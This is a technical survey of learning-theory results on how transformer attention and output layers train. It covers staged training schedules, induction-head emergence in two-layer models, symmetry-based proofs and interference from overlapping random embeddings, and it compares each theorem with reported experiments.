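For any frozen β, there is a target the network cannot learn, however its attention is trained. That target is the symbol s with the smallest β. If the β of s is at least 1, so are all the others, and the network never outputs a negative number. If it is below 1 and the network correctly gives a negative output for a word without s, inserting s into that word averages the output with another negative number, so the output stays negative.

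Training only the output fails for the symbol s with the lowest attention logit. In a word longer than d symbols, a single copy of s gets at most 1/(d + 1) of the attention. Its β would have to be of order d to change the prediction, but a β that large would make the output far too large on words containing only s.

Using d heads, each fixed on a different symbol, removes this obstacle, and training the output is then enough. Han and Ghoshdastidar prove that up to a constant times √d heads are not enough, provided that the norm of the output weights is at most d^(1/4), a condition that may not be necessary. The constant is so small that, by the estimates in their proof, the result covers two heads only once there are roughly 19,000 symbols.

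The paper's main negative theorem covers one attention step from uniform attention, followed by unlimited training of the output. For any starting β and any step size, there is a target for which the loss stays above 1/6912. This bound is weak, because every misclassified word adds at least ½ to the total loss before averaging, so an average loss of 1/6912 would still mean an accuracy of at least 99.97%. The theorem shows that this procedure can't learn every target perfectly, but only experiments can show whether the failure is large. It also doesn't cover taking many attention steps before training the output.

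The attention-only result is compatible with the max-margin theorems because it concerns the worst target for a β chosen without knowing the target. If β already has its ideal values, attention alone can learn the rest.

### Output, attention, output

In the positive theorem, all weights start at zero and training has three phases. The output takes one gradient step, attention takes one very large step, and then the output trains with attention fixed. For every target and every ε between 0 and 1, suitable step sizes bring the loss to at most ε. The last phase needs at least 4d·ln(16d/ε) steps, or about 2,260 for d = 50 and ε = 0.01.

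Han and Ghoshdastidar tested this with d = 50, 5d² = 12,500 training words, 2,500 test words and 50 random seeds. They compared training plans on the occurrence task and several others. A word is positive in OR if it contains at least one of two targets, and in AND if it contains both. In even pairs, the network must determine whether "ab" and "ba" occur an even number of times in total. In the in-context bigram task, it must find an earlier copy of the last token and predict the token that followed it. The table gives mean test accuracy.

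| Training plan | Occurrence | OR | AND | Even pairs | In-context bigram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention only | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.51 | 0.02 |
| Output only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.16 |
| Attention, then output | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.91 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Output, then attention | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Output, attention, output (random start) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
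| Output, attention, output (zero start) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Both together | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the occurrence task, the failures are far larger than the theorems guarantee. Accuracy is 0.76 when an attention step comes first, lower than the 0.86 reached when attention never trains. The standard deviation across seeds is 0.13 with attention first and 0.01 with output-only training. This would make sense if the result depends on how the random output weights rank the target.

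The theorem's step-size requirements are very conservative. For d = 50 and ε = 0.01, it requires an attention step of more than 20,000. The experiment used 1,000 in the same units. By the gradient formula, a step of that size, starting from zero, already raises the target's logit about 16 above the others. The experiment's first output step was also larger than the theorem allows.

Ordinary joint training follows the same order on this task. The gap in attention between the target and the next most attended symbol reaches 0.1 at step 31 and 0.9 at step 127, after the output has separated the target from the rest. But the target's β overshoots its ideal value and then comes back down while attention saturates. The three-phase proof doesn't explain this, because it freezes the output during the attention step. On even pairs, the output leads only briefly, and attention saturates before the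 output has finished learning.

### Where the schedule falls short

One head can't express AND, the exception mentioned earlier, so Han and Ghoshdastidar used four heads and replaced the single attention step with 1,250 smaller ones. From a random start, the three-phase plan reached an accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.94 for attention-only training and 0.99 for joint training. From a zero start, the four heads remained identical throughout and accuracy was 0.68.

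Under joint training, each head learned to attend to a different target. Under the three-phase plan, the first head saturated on one target, but training went wrong in the second head, which had an average attention gap of only about 0.4. A likely reason is that a frozen output can't adjust when one head has found a target. In joint training the output does adjust, which changes the error used to train the other head.

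Han and Ghoshdastidar attribute the success of attention-only training here to the number of heads, but they also drew the starting weights for AND with a standard deviation of 1, ten times as large as for the occurrence task. Larger random output weights give attention a stronger signal from the start, so the experiment can't separate the effect of more heads from that of larger starting weights.

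The positive theorem uses population gradients, but a corollary extends it to finite samples. The first two phases share one sample of at least C·d·ln d words, and the last phase uses a fresh sample of at least C·(ln d)/ε words. For any c > 0, with C depending on c, the loss on new words is then at most ε with probability at least 1 − 3d⁻ᶜ. The first sample is large enough to estimate each symbol's average share of the positive words, which is of order 1/d, with an error much smaller than 1/d. The required sample size grows only slightly faster than linearly in d, but the constant is very large. The proof's inequalities would require hundreds of millions of words at d = 50, whereas 12,500 were enough in the experiment.

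### How far ahead the output should be

Many proofs assume that the output layer learns much faster than attention, rather than imposing an order. Tian and colleagues study a one-layer model that predicts the next token, and they set the learning rate of the output layer, which they call the decoder, far above that of attention (η_Y ≫ η_Z). They can then solve for the decoder as if attention were constant and substitute the solution into the equation for attention.

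The signal that reaches attention rises and then falls. With K possible next tokens and a vocabulary of M tokens, it first grows in proportion to η_Y·t/K, as the decoder learns which tokens predict which continuation. It peaks between time K·ln M/η_Y and about twice that time, then shrinks almost as fast as 1/t because the decoder has removed most of the prediction error. For K = 10, M = 1,000 and η_Y = 1, the peak comes between about step 69 and step 138.

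This explains why attention in the model slows down before it settles on one token. After the turn, the bound on how much the dominant token can gain depends on time only through

¼·ln(C₀ + 2K(η_Z/η_Y)·ln²(M·η_Y·t/K)),

where C₀ is a constant and M is large. A faster decoder therefore ends with attention spread over more tokens. The formula is less secure than the model's other results, since Tian and colleagues derive it for a single uninformative token, with one query token shared by all sequences and several changing quantities treated as constant.

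In the paper's synthetic experiments, a faster-learning decoder did produce more diffuse attention, but only once η_Y exceeded about twice η_Z. Ordinary training usually gives all weights the same learning rate, so it falls below this threshold. The paper also reports training transformers with one and three layers on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, using standard parameters. Attention in the lowest layer became sparse and then almost stopped changing, although the learning rate stayed constant. This matches the predicted slowdown, but it is weak evidence for the assumption about the decoder, because attention also learns more slowly as the softmax saturates, whichever layer learns first.

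*Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* varies the relative speed directly. Its theorem covers a model with merged matrices, orthogonal informative tokens and N equally likely classes, each with b informative tokens of its own. Starting from zero, the output weights and the key-query weights each keep a fixed direction, so only two numbers change: the output scale u and the key-query scale q. Dividing one growth equation by the other gives

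dq/du = r·(N − 1)/(N·b)·(1 − a)·u,

where a is the attention on informative tokens and r is the learning rate of the key-query weights divided by that of the output weights. Time and the remaining error both cancel. For a given output scale, how far attention has moved depends on r.

The paper's simulations use five classes with 50 informative tokens each, and sequences with 5 informative and 50 uninformative positions. Uniform attention puts 9% of its weight on the informative positions. Solving the equations until the loss reaches 0.01 gives a share of 11% for r = 0.01, 36% for r = 1 and 96% for r = 100. All three models predict equally well, but only the r = 100 model has attention that shows which tokens matter.

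The same intervention increased attention to relevant words on three real datasets with labels that mark those words. The baseline used one learning rate for all weights, and the comparison raised the rate for the keys and queries by a factor of 20 to 100. In a six-layer model fine-tuned on SQuAD, a dataset of reading-comprehension questions, the share of examples with most of their attention on relevant words rose from 13% to 43%. In one-layer models, it rose from 42% to 77% on a grammar task and from 0% to 44% on hate-speech detection. Test performance changed by about one point or less. This is good evidence that the learning rates shape attention patterns outside the theorem's setting. But the output rate stayed fixed, so we can't tell from these experiments whether the higher ratio matters or only the faster training of attention. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the grammar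 model was trained with AdamW, a variant of Adam, or with stochastic gradient descent.

These findings are consistent with the case for output-first training, because attention needs both an informative output to start changing and an error that the output can't fix alone. A fast output helps attention in one task and holds it back in another, depending on how low the loss can go with uniform attention. In the occurrence task, a long word dilutes the target and no output can compensate, so an error remains that only attention can remove. In the class-prediction tasks, a large enough output scale brings the loss to zero even when attention is nearly uniform, so an output that learns quickly leaves no error for attention to correct.

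### What joint training theorems require

Existing joint theorems mostly use symmetry to control how the target of attention changes during training. In the proof by Wang and colleagues, symmetric data keep the value matrix growing along one fixed direction, so the positions that attention should select never change. *Faster Query-Key Learning Sharpens Attention in Self-Attention Models* uses the same approach. In both proofs, the scores change in size but keep their ranking, and this fixed ranking is the property of a frozen v that matters most for selection. Neither theorem would apply to the two-sentence example with the second start, where v initially favours "the".

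Han and Ghoshdastidar also describe analyses of joint training on more specific tasks. In their account, Yang, Kailkhura and colleagues (2024) showed that the first phase mainly trains the output on word co-occurrence, and Huang, Liang and Yang (2025) observed that attention learns slowly at first on even pairs and a parity task. Both analyses restrict input length, but they support the same early order under joint training, which the three-phase theorem alone can't.

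For general data, the available results concern minimizers instead of training runs. Julistiono, Tarzanagh and Azizan (2024), in *Optimizing Attention with Mirror Descent*, study a family of training rules that includes gradient descent and favours solutions that are small in different norms. With v frozen, they prove that W converges to a max-margin direction for each norm, again from a start close to that direction. When v trains as well, their theorem concerns the regularization path, which consists of the minimizers of the loss as the bounds on both sets of weights loosen. Under geometric conditions on the data, W approaches the direction that separates the chosen tokens from the rest, and v approaches the direction that separates the chosen tokens of the two classes.

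Since no fixed v defines the token scores here, the best tokens are those that let v separate the classes by the widest margin. Mixing in other tokens narrows that margin. The best tokens give attention a target that doesn't depend on the current v, but the target may not be unique. In the two-sentence example, selecting either "bad" or "the" in the second sentence gives the same margin.

Julistiono and colleagues also trained W and v together on a small synthetic dataset with three different norms. Both sets of weights approached the predicted directions, and the average attention on the best token tended to 1. The experiment suggests that joint training can follow the regularization path in a simple case, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. A single dataset also can't show how often training would settle on other tokens.

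## Training in stages in proofs about two-layer circuits

Theorems about joint training in one-layer models rely on symmetric data to keep the target of attention fixed during training. A second attention layer makes the target harder to fix, because each layer's gradient depends on what the other has learned. Most proofs about two-layer networks avoid this problem by training one group of weights at a time.

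### The induction head

Nearly all of these proofs concern the induction head, a circuit that predicts B after a sequence of the form A B … A. Elhage and colleagues introduced it in 2021, and Olsson and colleagues (2022) traced most in-context learning to it. In-context learning is the use of information in the prompt without changing the weights.

For the input "red 4 blue 7 green 1 blue", each token in the first layer attends to the one before it, so the vector at "7" gains a copy of "blue". In the second layer, the final "blue" attends to "7" because that position carries the copied "blue", and the output weights turn this into the prediction "7". The copying step is necessary because "7" and the final "blue" share no information beforehand. *What One Cannot, Two Can* (2025) cites a proof by Sanford and colleagues that a single layer with one head can do the task only if it is exponentially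 wider than a two-layer network.

Three numbers describe the circuit in this example. Let p be the share of attention that "7" gives to "blue" in the first layer, β the strength with which the second layer matches the query to copied tokens, and γ the output weight on whatever the second layer retrieves. The attention logit of "7" in the second layer is βp. The gradient in p contains the factor β, the gradient in β contains p, and both contain γ, so the first layer gets no gradient when β is zero and the second layer gets very little when p is small. All of these factors change during training, and two of them pass through a softmax. Freezing p near 1 removes the difficulty because the second layer then has fixed inputs and can be analyzed as a one-layer problem.

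### First layer, then second layer

Nichani and colleagues fix a graph that gives each position at most one parent. Each sequence gets its own random transition matrix, which sets the probabilities of each token given its parent. If the parent is always the previous position, each sequence is a Markov chain, and the best strategy is an induction head that averages over all earlier matches. After A B … A C … A, the head gives B and C a probability of one half each.

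The output weights are frozen, and the second layer's key-query matrix starts as a small multiple of the identity, so it already weakly matches equal tokens. Training updates only the first layer in the first stage and only the second layer in the second stage.

The initial matching is weak, so the loss is nearly linear in it. If position j attends to position k, the predicted probability of the token at j rises slightly whenever the token at k equals the last token in the sequence. This lowers the loss if the token at k predicts the token at j in the same way as the last token predicts the next one. When k is the parent of j, the gradient entry measures the χ²-mutual information between their tokens, which is zero if the tokens are independent. By the data processing inequality, information can't increase along a chain of dependent variables, so the largest entries are the ones for parents.

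A small example shows why each sequence needs its own transition matrix. Suppose there are two symbols, and in half the sequences each token repeats the previous one with probability 0.9, while in the other half it switches with probability 0.9. The gradient entries for attention to the same position and to the positions one, two and three steps back are then proportional to 0, 0.64, 0 and 0.41, so each position learns to attend to the one before it. If tokens tended to repeat in every sequence, with the same probability of 0.9, the entries would be 0.80, 0.64, 0.51 and 0.41, and each position would learn to attend to itself.

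Nichani and colleagues also trained the full two-layer model, including the output matrix, by gradient descent for 131,072 steps on several graphs. The position block of the first layer converged to the parent graph, and the matching block of the second layer and the relevant output block converged to the identity. All other entries stayed small. The final weights match the circuit that the theorem predicts, but they don't show the order in which the layers formed. When tokens had several parents, the trained networks spread the graph over several heads, a case the theorem doesn't cover.

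### Three stages for several parents

Chen and colleagues prove a result for several parents. Each head in their first layer attends to a window of earlier positions, and each starts with most of its attention on a different position. A feed-forward block gives each subset S of heads a coefficient c_S, which determines how much a match on that subset counts. A single number a sets how sharply the second layer favours matching positions. In the table, a₀ is the starting value of a, L is the sequence length, and the times omit factors that don't depend on L.

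| Stage | What trains | What stays frozen | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coefficients c_S | First-layer heads and a, at their starting values | One subset takes over | log L / a₀ |
| 2 | Position weights of the first-layer heads | Learned coefficients, and a at a₀ | Each head in that subset copies one token | L / a₀ |
| 3 | The number a | Everything else | The second layer favours exact matches | At most (log L)² |

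The last entry comes from integrating the theorem's growth rates for a until it reaches (log L)/8, where the guarantee ends.

The first stage may select a subset that omits some of the true parents. When all token combinations are equally common, it selects the subset with the largest χ²-mutual information divided by d^|S|, where d is the number of symbols and |S| is the size of the subset. With three symbols, adding a second parent raises this score only if it more than triples the information. Penalizing larger subsets makes sense for finite sequences, since exact matches on more tokens are rarer. For a sequence of L tokens, the trained network differs from the ideal matching rule by at most a constant times L^(−1/8). That factor is 0.56 for 100 tokens and still 0.18 for a million, so the bound is weak at practical lengths.

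Much of the circuit is in place before the second stage begins. With three heads, the theorem's starting condition requires each head to put at least 98.9% of its attention on its assigned position, even assuming the most favourable data. (Chen and colleagues started their simulation at 91%.) So the theorem shows that existing assignments of heads to positions become sharper, but not how heads that start out alike would come to attend to different positions.

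The times in the table also weaken Chen and colleagues' argument that the different convergence rates would produce the stages without a schedule. Because a₀ must be at most of order L^(−3/2), the first two stages take at least order L^(3/2)·log L and L^(5/2) respectively, while the third is by far the shortest. If a could train from the beginning, its gradient would immediately be of order 1 under the paper's approximations. Then a would grow early and speed up the other two blocks, whose gradients are proportional to it. The blocks could still converge in an order similar to the schedule, but the convergence rates don't establish this.

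When Chen and colleagues trained all the weights together, a wrong subset led at first, and the loss dropped sharply once the right subset overtook it. The first-stage theorem rules out such a lead when the coefficients start equal, because the right subset then grows fastest from the start. The joint run also included trainable query, key and value matrices in the first layer, so it isn't clear whether the wrong subset's early lead came from dropping the schedule or from adding these weights. At the end of training, the query and key matrices were close to zero and the value matrix was close to a multiple of the identity, which supports leaving them out of the theorem.

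### Longer histories and layer normalization

*What One Cannot, Two Can* shows that two layers with one head each can represent an induction head that matches the last k tokens, for any k. Earlier constructions needed a third layer or a number of heads that grew with k. The training theorem covers only first-order chains (k = 1) and a simplified network. The first stage trains the first layer's position weights without layer normalization. The second stage restores layer normalization and trains only the number that scales the second layer's attention logits.

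Omitting layer normalization probably matters more for longer histories. In the construction, the network stores the last k tokens as a weighted average of one-hot vectors, with weights proportional to powers of 3, so that each history has its own code. For k = 2 and symbols A and B, suppose the query's history is B followed by A. Its code is (0.25, 0.75), and the inner product with an exact match is 0.625. The wrong history B B has the code (0, 1) and a higher inner product of 0.75, so attention would give it more weight. Layer normalization rescales all codes to length 1, after which the exact match scores 1 and B B scores 0.95. If the same method were applied to k = 2, a first stage without normalization would therefore give a misleading signal about which histories match.

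The problem disappears for k = 1 once the first layer attends to a single token, because every code is then one-hot. The theorem shows that gradient descent can find the first-order induction head in this architecture, but whether it can find the general construction remains open.

### Symmetry instead of a schedule

Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, train both layers and the output at the same time. Their model receives N item-label pairs followed by a repeat of one item, and must output that item's label. Each sequence uses new random vectors for items, labels and positions. A fixed matrix M links the position vector of each label to that of its item.

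The network has merged key-query matrices and no value matrices. Each layer appends its output to the existing vectors instead of adding it to them, which keeps original and copied information apart. Nichani and colleagues and Chen and colleagues also use this design, known as a disentangled transformer. For vectors of dimension D, the network has 28D² weights, or 28,672 when D = 32.

Three assumptions replace the stages:

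- All weights start at zero.
- Training uses the population gradient.
- The data are isotropic, meaning that rotating all items and labels together, or all position vectors, leaves their distribution unchanged.

Under these assumptions, the weights stay in a 19-dimensional subspace for all values of D and N. Let G be the expected gradient of a block of weights that compares items with items. Rotating the data by a matrix E changes G to EᵀGE but leaves the data distribution unchanged, so EᵀGE must equal G for every rotation. Only multiples of the identity satisfy this, so the block reduces to one number. For a block that compares items with positions, flipping the sign of only one group gives G = −G, so the block stays at zero. Blocks that compare positions with positions can also use M, which adds a second number to each. This leaves 3 numbers in the first layer, 12 in the second and 4 in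 the output.

The argument works however strongly the layers influence each other, which is why it needs no schedule. But it doesn't show which of the 19 numbers will grow. In runs with stochastic gradient descent, three did:

- α makes each label attend to the item before it.
- β makes the query attend to the label that carries a copy of the same item.
- γ outputs the label that the second layer retrieved.

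The loss fell as these three grew, and holding the other sixteen at zero left the training curves almost unchanged, if slightly faster. (Reddy had proposed a three-number model of this kind in 2023, but without deriving it from gradient descent on the weights.)

A second theorem trains only α, β and γ, by gradient flow from zero. It also assumes that all vectors are orthonormal and that the query always refers to the last pair. This removes the schedule, but the other sixteen of the nineteen numbers stay frozen for the whole run, and only the experiment justifies freezing them.

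The theorem shows that γ is the first to reach ½, after a time of order N. Then comes β, then α, both after times of order N². While attention is nearly uniform and N is large, the paper's equations simplify to

dγ/dt = (1 − γ)/N, dβ/dt = γ·exp(α)/(2N²), dα/dt = β·dβ/dt.

As in one layer, the output can learn first because it gets a useful signal even from uniform attention. The second layer can learn next because, under uniform attention, each label already contains a faint copy of its item. The first layer can learn only once β has grown, because its growth rate is proportional to β.

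Nichani and colleagues train the layers in the opposite order. Their schedule works because the second layer starts with a weak version of the right matching rule, which gives the first layer a gradient. If we read this starting point as the state of the network after β has begun to grow, the schedule is compatible with the order that Muşat and colleagues derive. It doesn't explain where the initial matching comes from.

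The stages also overlap. The last equation gives α = β²/2, so α is already 0.5 when β reaches 1. The two are equal at 2, and after that α, the first layer's number, is larger. The final rise is so abrupt because each layer's growth speeds up the other's, an effect that a schedule leaves out if it finishes one layer before starting the other.

### How standard training compared

Muşat and colleagues also trained a more standard two-layer transformer, with separate key, query and value matrices, random initialization and embeddings of dimension 2,048. They trained it with AdamW for 300 steps on sequences of eight pairs. The blocks that form an induction head came to dominate both key-query products and the output, with some noise elsewhere. The final circuit therefore doesn't depend on zero initialization, merged matrices or population gradients, at least on this task.

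The evidence on timing is narrower. To check the N² law, Muşat and colleagues trained only the three numbers, with orthonormal inputs and the query fixed to the last pair. They lowered the threshold for α and β from 0.5 to 0.1 to show their separation more clearly. This confirms the theorem within its assumptions, but it doesn't show that a full transformer trained with Adam takes time proportional to N², or that its layers form in the same order.

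In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extend the symmetry argument to attention networks with several heads and layers, and to a class of tasks that includes matching longer histories and following chains of associations. They prove that training stays in a similar subspace if it starts there, but they show only by experiment that training from a random start moves toward it. For one head per layer, blocks of two tokens and no fixed associations between tokens, their construction again gives 3, 12 and 4 directions.

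### Plateaus and competing circuits

Solving the simplified equations for N = 100 shows how long a run without a schedule can go before the loss visibly improves. γ reaches ½ at about time 70, β at 9,700 and α at 17,200. The loss starts at 1, soon falls to 0.995 and stays there until about time 25,000, when it drops steeply.

Muşat and colleagues define in-context learning as having emerged once all three numbers exceed ½, which here happens at time 17,200. At that point the query's attention to the right label is only 0.504%, compared with 0.500% under uniform attention, so the circuit is not yet useful. Even at time 20,000 the model has learned almost nothing measurable, although the induction head counts as formed under the theorem. The N² law seems to hold under a stricter definition too, since the steep drop comes at roughly 2.5N² in the simplified equations.

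Training schedules can shorten or hide such plateaus. With nearly uniform attention and frozen output weights, the network of Nichani and colleagues already predicts each token's frequency in the sequence. They discuss experiments by Edelman and colleagues (2024), in which ordinary training reached this solution first and only later used pairs of neighbouring tokens. The staged proof starts at the first solution and treats the escape from it as a separate training problem, so it can't be used to predict how long ordinary training would remain there.

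Competition between circuits is harder to study with a staged proof, because a rival solution that needs several blocks to change together can't form when only one block trains. The symmetry theorem of Muşat and colleagues excludes an important rival, memorization, through its data: every sequence uses new random vectors, so there are no lasting associations to store in the weights. In the later paper, Muşat and colleagues allow fixed associations and find that the statistics of the data determine whether the model learns in context or memorizes. When several in-context circuits can solve the same task, the starting weights determine which one forms, with sharp boundaries between the regions that favour each circuit.

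Proofs that assume exact zero initialization can't show this dependence on the starting point, since they cover only one. A training schedule can also determine which circuit is built by setting which weights train first. The staged theorems are therefore most reliable as proofs that gradient descent can build a particular circuit from a favourable start. They are much weaker evidence about how long ordinary training takes, or which circuit it builds when several would work.

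## Orthogonal, one-hot and random embeddings

The circuit proofs above mostly use one-hot or orthonormal vectors, so that matching one token doesn't disturb another. Language models can't make all their token embeddings orthogonal, because their vocabularies are larger than their embedding dimension.

A training step can raise the logit of token x for a query u of length 1 by adding c·xuᵀ to the merged matrix W. This also changes the logit of any other token x′ by c(x′·x), which is zero only if x and x′ are perpendicular.

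Now draw the embeddings at random in d dimensions, with independent Gaussian entries of variance 1/d. Each vector has a length of about 1, and the inner product of two different vectors has a standard deviation of 1/√d. For d = 100, a typical overlap is 0.1. With a vocabulary of V = 10,000 tokens, the largest overlap among the 50 million pairs is about 0.6. (In this section V is the size of the vocabulary, not the value matrix.)

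Even overlaps as small as 0.1 cause large interference when they add up over 10,000 tokens. Suppose training pushes every token's logit by 1, up or down at random. Each logit then receives its own change of 1 plus 9,999 stray changes of about 0.1 each, whose sum has a standard deviation of √(V/d) = 10. For a given query, all 10,000 logits depend on the 100 numbers in Wu, so they can't all be set independently. The model can still learn a rule that needs only a few directions, provided that the signal along those directions is stronger than the interference.

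### Position vectors that make selection easy

In the sparse selection task of Wang and colleagues, the model must average the vectors at q listed positions. Each token contains random content and a position vector eᵢ, and the query contains a vector e_y that encodes the list. With one-hot positions, e_y is the sum of the listed position vectors, so e_y·eᵢ is 1 for a target and 0 for every other position. If the position block of W is C times the identity, each target gets a logit of C and every other position gets 0. Training only has to increase C, because the encoding already separates the targets from the other positions.

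One-hot vectors need one dimension per position. To save dimensions, Wang and colleagues use random vectors with entries of ±1/√dₑ, where dₑ is of order q·log(T)/δ² for sequences of length T. No two vectors overlap by more than δ. If e_y were a plain sum of the target vectors, these overlaps could make attention to the targets uneven. With three targets and δ = 0.1, the logits of two targets could differ by up to 0.2C, so at C = 10 one target could get 7.4 times as much attention as another. More training would make the imbalance worse. The paper avoids this by correcting e_y for the overlaps among the targets, so that its inner product is exactly 1 with each target and at most δ/(1 − 2δ) in size with any other position. For δ = 0.1, that bound is 0.125. The model receives the corrected vector as input rather than learning the correction.

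Random embeddings also complicate the proof. With one fixed set of random vectors, some pairs of positions overlap more than others, which breaks the symmetry that reduced the weights to two numbers. Wang and colleagues restore it with a stochastic encoding, which draws new position vectors throughout training. Flipping the sign of one coordinate in all the position vectors, or swapping two coordinates, leaves their inner products unchanged. The gradient averaged over the random encodings therefore has no preferred coordinate or pair of coordinates, and the position block stays a multiple of the identity. (Muşat and colleagues used rotations of the data in the same way.) Overlaps still perturb the attention weights in any single draw, but they don't push W in a consistent direction.

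The theorem requires δ below 0.1. Overlap between embeddings adds a term of order T^((2−2δ)/(1−3δ))/η to the bound on training time, where η is the step size. As δ increases from 0 and approaches 0.1, the exponent rises from 2 to about 2.57, which makes the term about 20 times larger for T = 200.

Random embeddings need fewer dimensions than one-hot embeddings only when sequences are long. To keep the overlap between every pair of 200 positions below 0.1, random sign vectors need a dimension dₑ of about 1,650, whereas one-hot vectors need 200. For a million positions, random sign vectors need about 5,000 dimensions and one-hot vectors need a million. The paper's simulation used 170 dimensions for 200 positions. At that size, about a fifth of random pairs overlap by more than 0.1, but training still converged, so the method seems to tolerate more overlap than the proof allows.

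The stochastic encoding also helps with longer sequences. Since the trained W is a multiple of the identity, it contains nothing about particular positions and works with any encoding that meets the overlap condition. Wang and colleagues prove that if the loss is ε at length T₁, the loss at a longer length T₂ is at most of order (T₂/T₁)²ε, provided dₑ is large enough for T₂. They trained models at length 200 and tested them at 250, 300, 350 and 400. With the stochastic encoding, the error at all four longer lengths went to zero within about 10,000 steps, but with a fixed encoding it levelled off above zero. This is probably because training on a fixed encoding fits W to the particular overlaps among the first 200 position vectors.

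### Attention that sees only positions

Token content could interfere with position selection too, since a full key-query matrix also compares token contents with each other and with positions. *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) removes these comparisons by using "position-only" attention, where the logits depend only on orthonormal position vectors and the value matrix acts only on token content. The network learns to imitate a teacher that averages the tokens at K fixed positions for each output and then applies a linear map, with or without a simple nonlinearity. Convolution with average pooling has this form.

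Besides removing interference, the restriction makes the attention weights the same for every input, because the position vectors are the same. Training therefore learns a fixed table of mixing weights and cannot learn a rule such as "attend to the earlier copy of this word". In the task of Wang and colleagues, the targets at least change from input to input, because the query lists them.

The dynamics then reduce to three numbers. Zhang and colleagues prove matching upper and lower bounds on the population loss, whose gap from its minimum shrinks in proportion to 1/t after t steps. They show that for sparse selection, the reduced loss has essentially the same form as that in the earlier proof. Fixing the targets therefore changes the optimization problem very little when the data are symmetric Gaussian vectors.

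To justify the restriction, they trained a model with all the blocks in place and found that only the position block of the key-query matrix and the content block of the value matrix moved substantially. This is good evidence for the restriction when the teacher's choice of positions doesn't depend on content, but not when it does, because the other blocks would then have something to learn.

The proof also relies on every position carrying information. Zhang and colleagues tested this type of attention on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, with the first layer of a small convolutional network as the teacher. Each image had 81 patches, and the teacher averaged groups of nine. The trained attention matched the teacher's groups except for the first and last nine patches, which are mostly blank background. Moving attention from one blank patch to another doesn't change the output, so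 the loss is the same for either patch, even with orthogonal position vectors.

### Recalling facts with overlapping tokens

Vural and colleagues study how overlap between token embeddings affects both what attention selects and what the network can store. Each input is a sequence of L tokens drawn uniformly from the vocabulary. One token, at a random position, is informative, and the label is a fixed one-to-one function of that token. The network has to find this token and recall its label.

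A trigger vector marks the informative token. The network adds it to the token's embedding when it computes the attention logits, but not when it averages the tokens. The query is the same vector for every sequence. The network therefore only has to learn to attend to the trigger, as if an earlier layer had already found and flagged the right token. All embeddings are random Gaussian vectors, and d is smaller than V.

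Overlap limits storage even if attention is perfect. The simplest value matrix for this task is the sum, over all facts, of the label's vector times the transpose of the token's vector. When the network looks up a token, the correct label gets a score of about 1. Each of the other V − 1 facts adds a stray contribution of about 1/d, the product of two overlaps. Their sum has a standard deviation of about √V/d, so recall requires d² to be larger than V. Vural and colleagues take this condition, d² ≳ V, from Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2025). The ≳ omits constants and powers of log V, which matter in practice. For V = 10,000, the simple matrix would recall almost nothing at d = 100 and roughly 80% of the facts at d = 500.

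### Three steps and the noise they must overcome

Training uses one set of N examples for all three steps, and both trained matrices start at zero.

1. A small step on the value matrix. Attention is uniform, so this step in effect counts how often each label occurs together with each token anywhere in the sequence. The correct pairs occur together slightly more often than chance.
2. A very large step on the key-query matrix. It uses these weak associations to raise the logit of the trigger.
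3. A large step on the value matrix, with attention now on the informative token. What remains is a linearly separable problem.

Everything depends on the second step, which has to raise the trigger's logit by more than it disturbs the logits of ordinary tokens. The theorem guarantees accuracy approaching 1 as V grows if

1/(VL²) ≳ 1/(N√L·d·min(d, L)) + 1/(N√(Vd)·min(d, L)).

The left side is the signal. One factor of 1/L comes from the first step, where the informative token makes up only 1/L of the average. The other comes from the softmax, which passes on only about 1/L of a change in one token's logit when attention is uniform. The factor 1/V reflects how rarely each token is the informative one.

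The first term on the right is gradient noise. In a finite sample, each label also occurs with uninformative tokens by chance, and the first step stores these associations along with the real ones. Overlapping embeddings then spread them to the logits of other tokens.

The last term, the mean bias, arises because the embeddings of the whole vocabulary don't average to zero and some labels are more common in the sample than others. The first step links the more common labels to the average token. In the second step, each token's logit shifts according to the token's overlap with that average. This shift would cancel in the softmax if the embeddings were orthonormal, because every token would have the same overlap, but with random embeddings the overlap varies. Vural and colleagues suggest that a normalization layer that centres the tokens might reduce the bias, but they leave the question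 open.

Both noise terms shrink as N or d grows, so more data can make up for fewer dimensions. In the model with attention and a value matrix only, the mean bias is the binding constraint, and the full condition becomes

d² ≳ max(V, V^(2/3)·L^(8/3)/N^(4/3)).

The table works this out for V = 10,000, without constants and logarithms.

| Sequence length L | Examples N | d² needed for storage | d² needed against the mean bias | Resulting d |
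|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 464 | 100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 215,000 | about 460 |

With 10,000 examples, sequence length L doesn't affect the required embedding dimension until L reaches about 316. Beyond that point, the required dimension grows as L^(4/3). At L = 10,000 it equals the vocabulary size V, so random embeddings are no smaller than one-hot ones. A hundred times as much data reduces the required dimension at this length by a factor of about 22. These last two cases lie at the edge of the theorem's range, since it assumes L is a power of V with an exponent strictly below 1.

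### How the predictions compare with experiments

Vural and colleagues ran the three-step algorithm over a range of V and d and measured how the parameter count, d², had to grow with V. When L was proportional to √V, the growth matched the storage limit, d² proportional to V. When L was proportional to V, the measured exponent was 2.02 with about V·log V examples and 1.42 with V^1.5 examples, compared with predictions of 2 and 1.32.

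These are close matches, and they include the case L = V that the theorem leaves out. But the fitted lines mark the smallest d at which accuracy reached 10%, 12.5% or 15%, which is far above chance for a large vocabulary but far below the near-perfect recall that the theorem guarantees. The experiments support the predicted exponents where learning begins, but they don't show how many dimensions reliable recall would need.

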